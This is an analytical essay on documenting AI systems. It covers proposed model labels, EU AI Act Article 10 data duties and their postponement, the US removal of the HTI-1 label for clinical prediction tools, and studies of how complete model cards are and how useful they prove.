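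Ghassemi wants labels to state the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. A hospital should know, for instance, whether the training data include the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical practice was very different, and where the patients lived, because models often do worse in a new location. The approved uses matter more for a chatbot-like model that can do many tasks. A developer might have tested such a model only for turning doctors' notes into billing codes, and found that it overbilled for some conditions. The label could disclose this and warn hospitals not to use the model to decide who sees a specialist.

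The labels fit Ghassemi's earlier argument for thorough testing, since they show a hospital what testing a model has had. Ghassemi wants developers' claims validated, possibly with the help of federal health agencies, before anyone uses the model.

### What Article 10 requires, and when

In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act will make some of these practices legal duties for high-risk systems trained on data. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must have suitable practices for managing their training and test data, covering "the relevant design choices", data preparation such as labelling, and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination.

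Article 10's wording on assumptions comes close to requiring developers to think about construct validity. A developer that used medical spending to measure illness would have to state that assumption. However, the article does not specifically require the developer to compare spending with another measure of illness, or to list the targets it rejected.

A strict regulator might have a stronger case under another part of the article, which requires data to be relevant and, as far as possible, free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". A developer could call the school's list of referrals free of errors, but the regulator could reply that many of the labels were wrong for the purpose of finding pupils who need help.

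These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
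| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring model in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without meeting Article 10. Cooley lists August 2, 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) links that date to Article 111(2), which also contains the exemption for existing systems, so the 2030 deadline may not apply to a new system that a city buys.

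Under the July amendments, developers may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and with safeguards. The EU had considered a looser rule. The stricter one protects privacy but could make it harder to measure a model's errors or an explanation's fidelity for each group.

### The end of the US label for clinical predictions

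The United States already requires a label for some medical prediction tools, but is about to abolish it. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified medical records software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, such as a sepsis alarm, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these facts, including who developed and funded the tool, what it is and is not meant for, and descriptions of the training and test data, all in plain language.

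The rule always had large gaps. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* notes that it generally did not cover tools built by hospitals or by companies other than records companies, and that hospitals had to work out what the information meant. The rule would cover Epic's sepsis alarm because Epic is a records company, but it would probably have exempted a separately supplied tool such as Impact Pro.

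The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the software, published a new rule on October 28, 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes the label and the duty to manage the tools' risks. The final text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the wider changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, the two requirements formally remain in force until December 28, 2026.

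When the office proposed removing the label, it said the label had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In the final rule, it added that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

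The commenters' point is reasonable, because a doctor treating a patient has little time to read about training data, while someone deciding whether to buy the tool has more. This shows that the office judged the label by the wrong readers, but it doesn't show that the label led hospitals to buy better tools.

A good label for the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm would have disclosed that Epic identified sepsis from billing records, which might have made a hospital suspicious. But it would probably also have included Epic's own accuracy figures, which were much higher than the Michigan researchers' result. A hospital that trusted even a complete label would have overestimated the alarm's accuracy, and would have needed to test the alarm on its own patients to discover this.

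Records from a system in use can reveal problems that no label would. Nonalgorithmic describes a six-state Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. The records also showed that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers without announcing it.

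Once the federal duties end, hospitals can still use their contracts to ask for the 31 facts, and can keep records of how often staff overrule a tool. Large hospitals may do so, but small ones may lack the bargaining power and staff.

### How complete the documents are

Most developers do not document their models fully even when a template exists. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The training section had content in 74.3% of the cards, but the limitations section had content in only 17.4% and the evaluation section in 15.4%. Just 2% had anything on environmental impact, and software had apparently written most of those entries.

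*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 cards from the same site and found some information on evaluation in more than 90% of them. The difference may come from the much smaller sample, or from counting information anywhere on a card rather than in a particular section. The two studies are closer on limitations, because *AI Transparency Atlas* found that cards often mentioned limitations, bias and safety but rarely described them in depth.

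*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that the most popular models in its Hugging Face sample were no better documented than the others, while companies' own model cards tended to be more complete. It also found that much of the information was vague.

Developers are most likely to write about how they built a model and least likely to explain in detail where it fails. But a hospital or an employer deciding whether to use the model needs the information about failures more.

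### What stops people from fixing problems

For *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people who develop AI systems and surveyed another 23. Most of the interviewees said they lacked both tools for the later stages of a project and practical advice on applying principles such as fairness. Twenty of the 34 participants had dealt with privacy in their projects, but only 13 had dealt with fairness. The researchers suspect that some developers may not recognise a fairness problem when they have one.

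The participants most often agreed that they cared about trustworthy AI because they wanted to avoid breaking the law and improve quality. If that is typical, delaying legal duties could lead companies to put less effort into safeguards. But the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and wanted people who already knew something about the subject, so the average developer may care less about it.

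Even with better tools, someone would still have to justify the cost of checks that might show the project was a mistake. Some of Weerts's interviewees found it hard to justify even a random sample.

### Whether safeguards lead to better decisions

In interviews, people tend to like the idea of simple labels. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners labels that summarised how well an image-recognition model performed and how much computing power it needed. The design was modelled on the EU's energy labels. Participants thought the labels would help people without technical training choose a model. One called them "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

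Fischer and colleagues conclude that labels are valuable for increasing trust. Their interviews show that people expect labels to be useful, but not that labels led anyone to choose a better model. Earlier experiments also produced conflicting results on whether AI labels increase trust, and more trust would be harmful if the model were untrustworthy.

A direct test would give hospital purchasing teams a choice of prediction tools, some with a serious fault, and provide full model cards to half of the teams. If the teams with cards bought fewer faulty tools, the cards would have improved their decisions. None of these studies of documents made this comparison. Even a positive result would not prove that patients benefited, since a hospital could buy a good tool and use it badly.

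Some of the work that a document might record has better evidence behind it. Detailed guidelines made labellers more consistent, although consistent labels can still be unfair. Changing the hospital algorithm's target removed most of the disparity in its scores, but the researchers did not measure the patients' later health. The heatmaps, by contrast, made little difference to doctors who received biased advice.

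These results support testing particular changes rather than assuming that a complete set of documents makes a system safe. They also suggest that a small budget would do the most good if spent on comparing the target with a second measure. This comparison may need only a few hundred records, and it can overturn a whole project, as it did in the call-centre example.

### When paperwork makes a bad project look good

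Smart Check underwent privacy and human rights assessments but still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Critics can reasonably say that such paperwork makes things worse, because each completed assessment gives officials another reason to continue and objectors another approval to argue against. Baldassarre and colleagues cite a similar complaint about companies' voluntary AI principles, which critics say can turn a social problem into a technical one or help companies avoid regulation.

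Ghassemi answers that people work more carefully when they know they will have to disclose what they did. In the MIT News interview, Ghassemi gives the example of a developer who would not want to admit training a model only on conversations with male chatbot users. Thinking about whose data to include, and from what period, can also alert a developer to problems before anyone uses the model. This is plausible, but a developer with something to hide could also write a vague disclosure, and many model cards are vague.

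Records also help a project's opponents. Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check because it had seen the plans, and journalists could compare the model's errors across groups because the city had kept the results. Without these records, the city might have built the same model, and nobody outside would have known how it performed.

Both sides can be right, depending on who reads the documents and what those readers can do about them. The practitioners interviewed by Fischer and colleagues disagreed about whether companies should certify their own models or leave it to others, but cared a lot about the certifier's credibility. The call-centre company promised to drop its model if a practice call worked as well. If it had already paid for the model and only its own staff read the sheet, it could easily decide that one more recruit in every hundred was too small a difference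 to matter.
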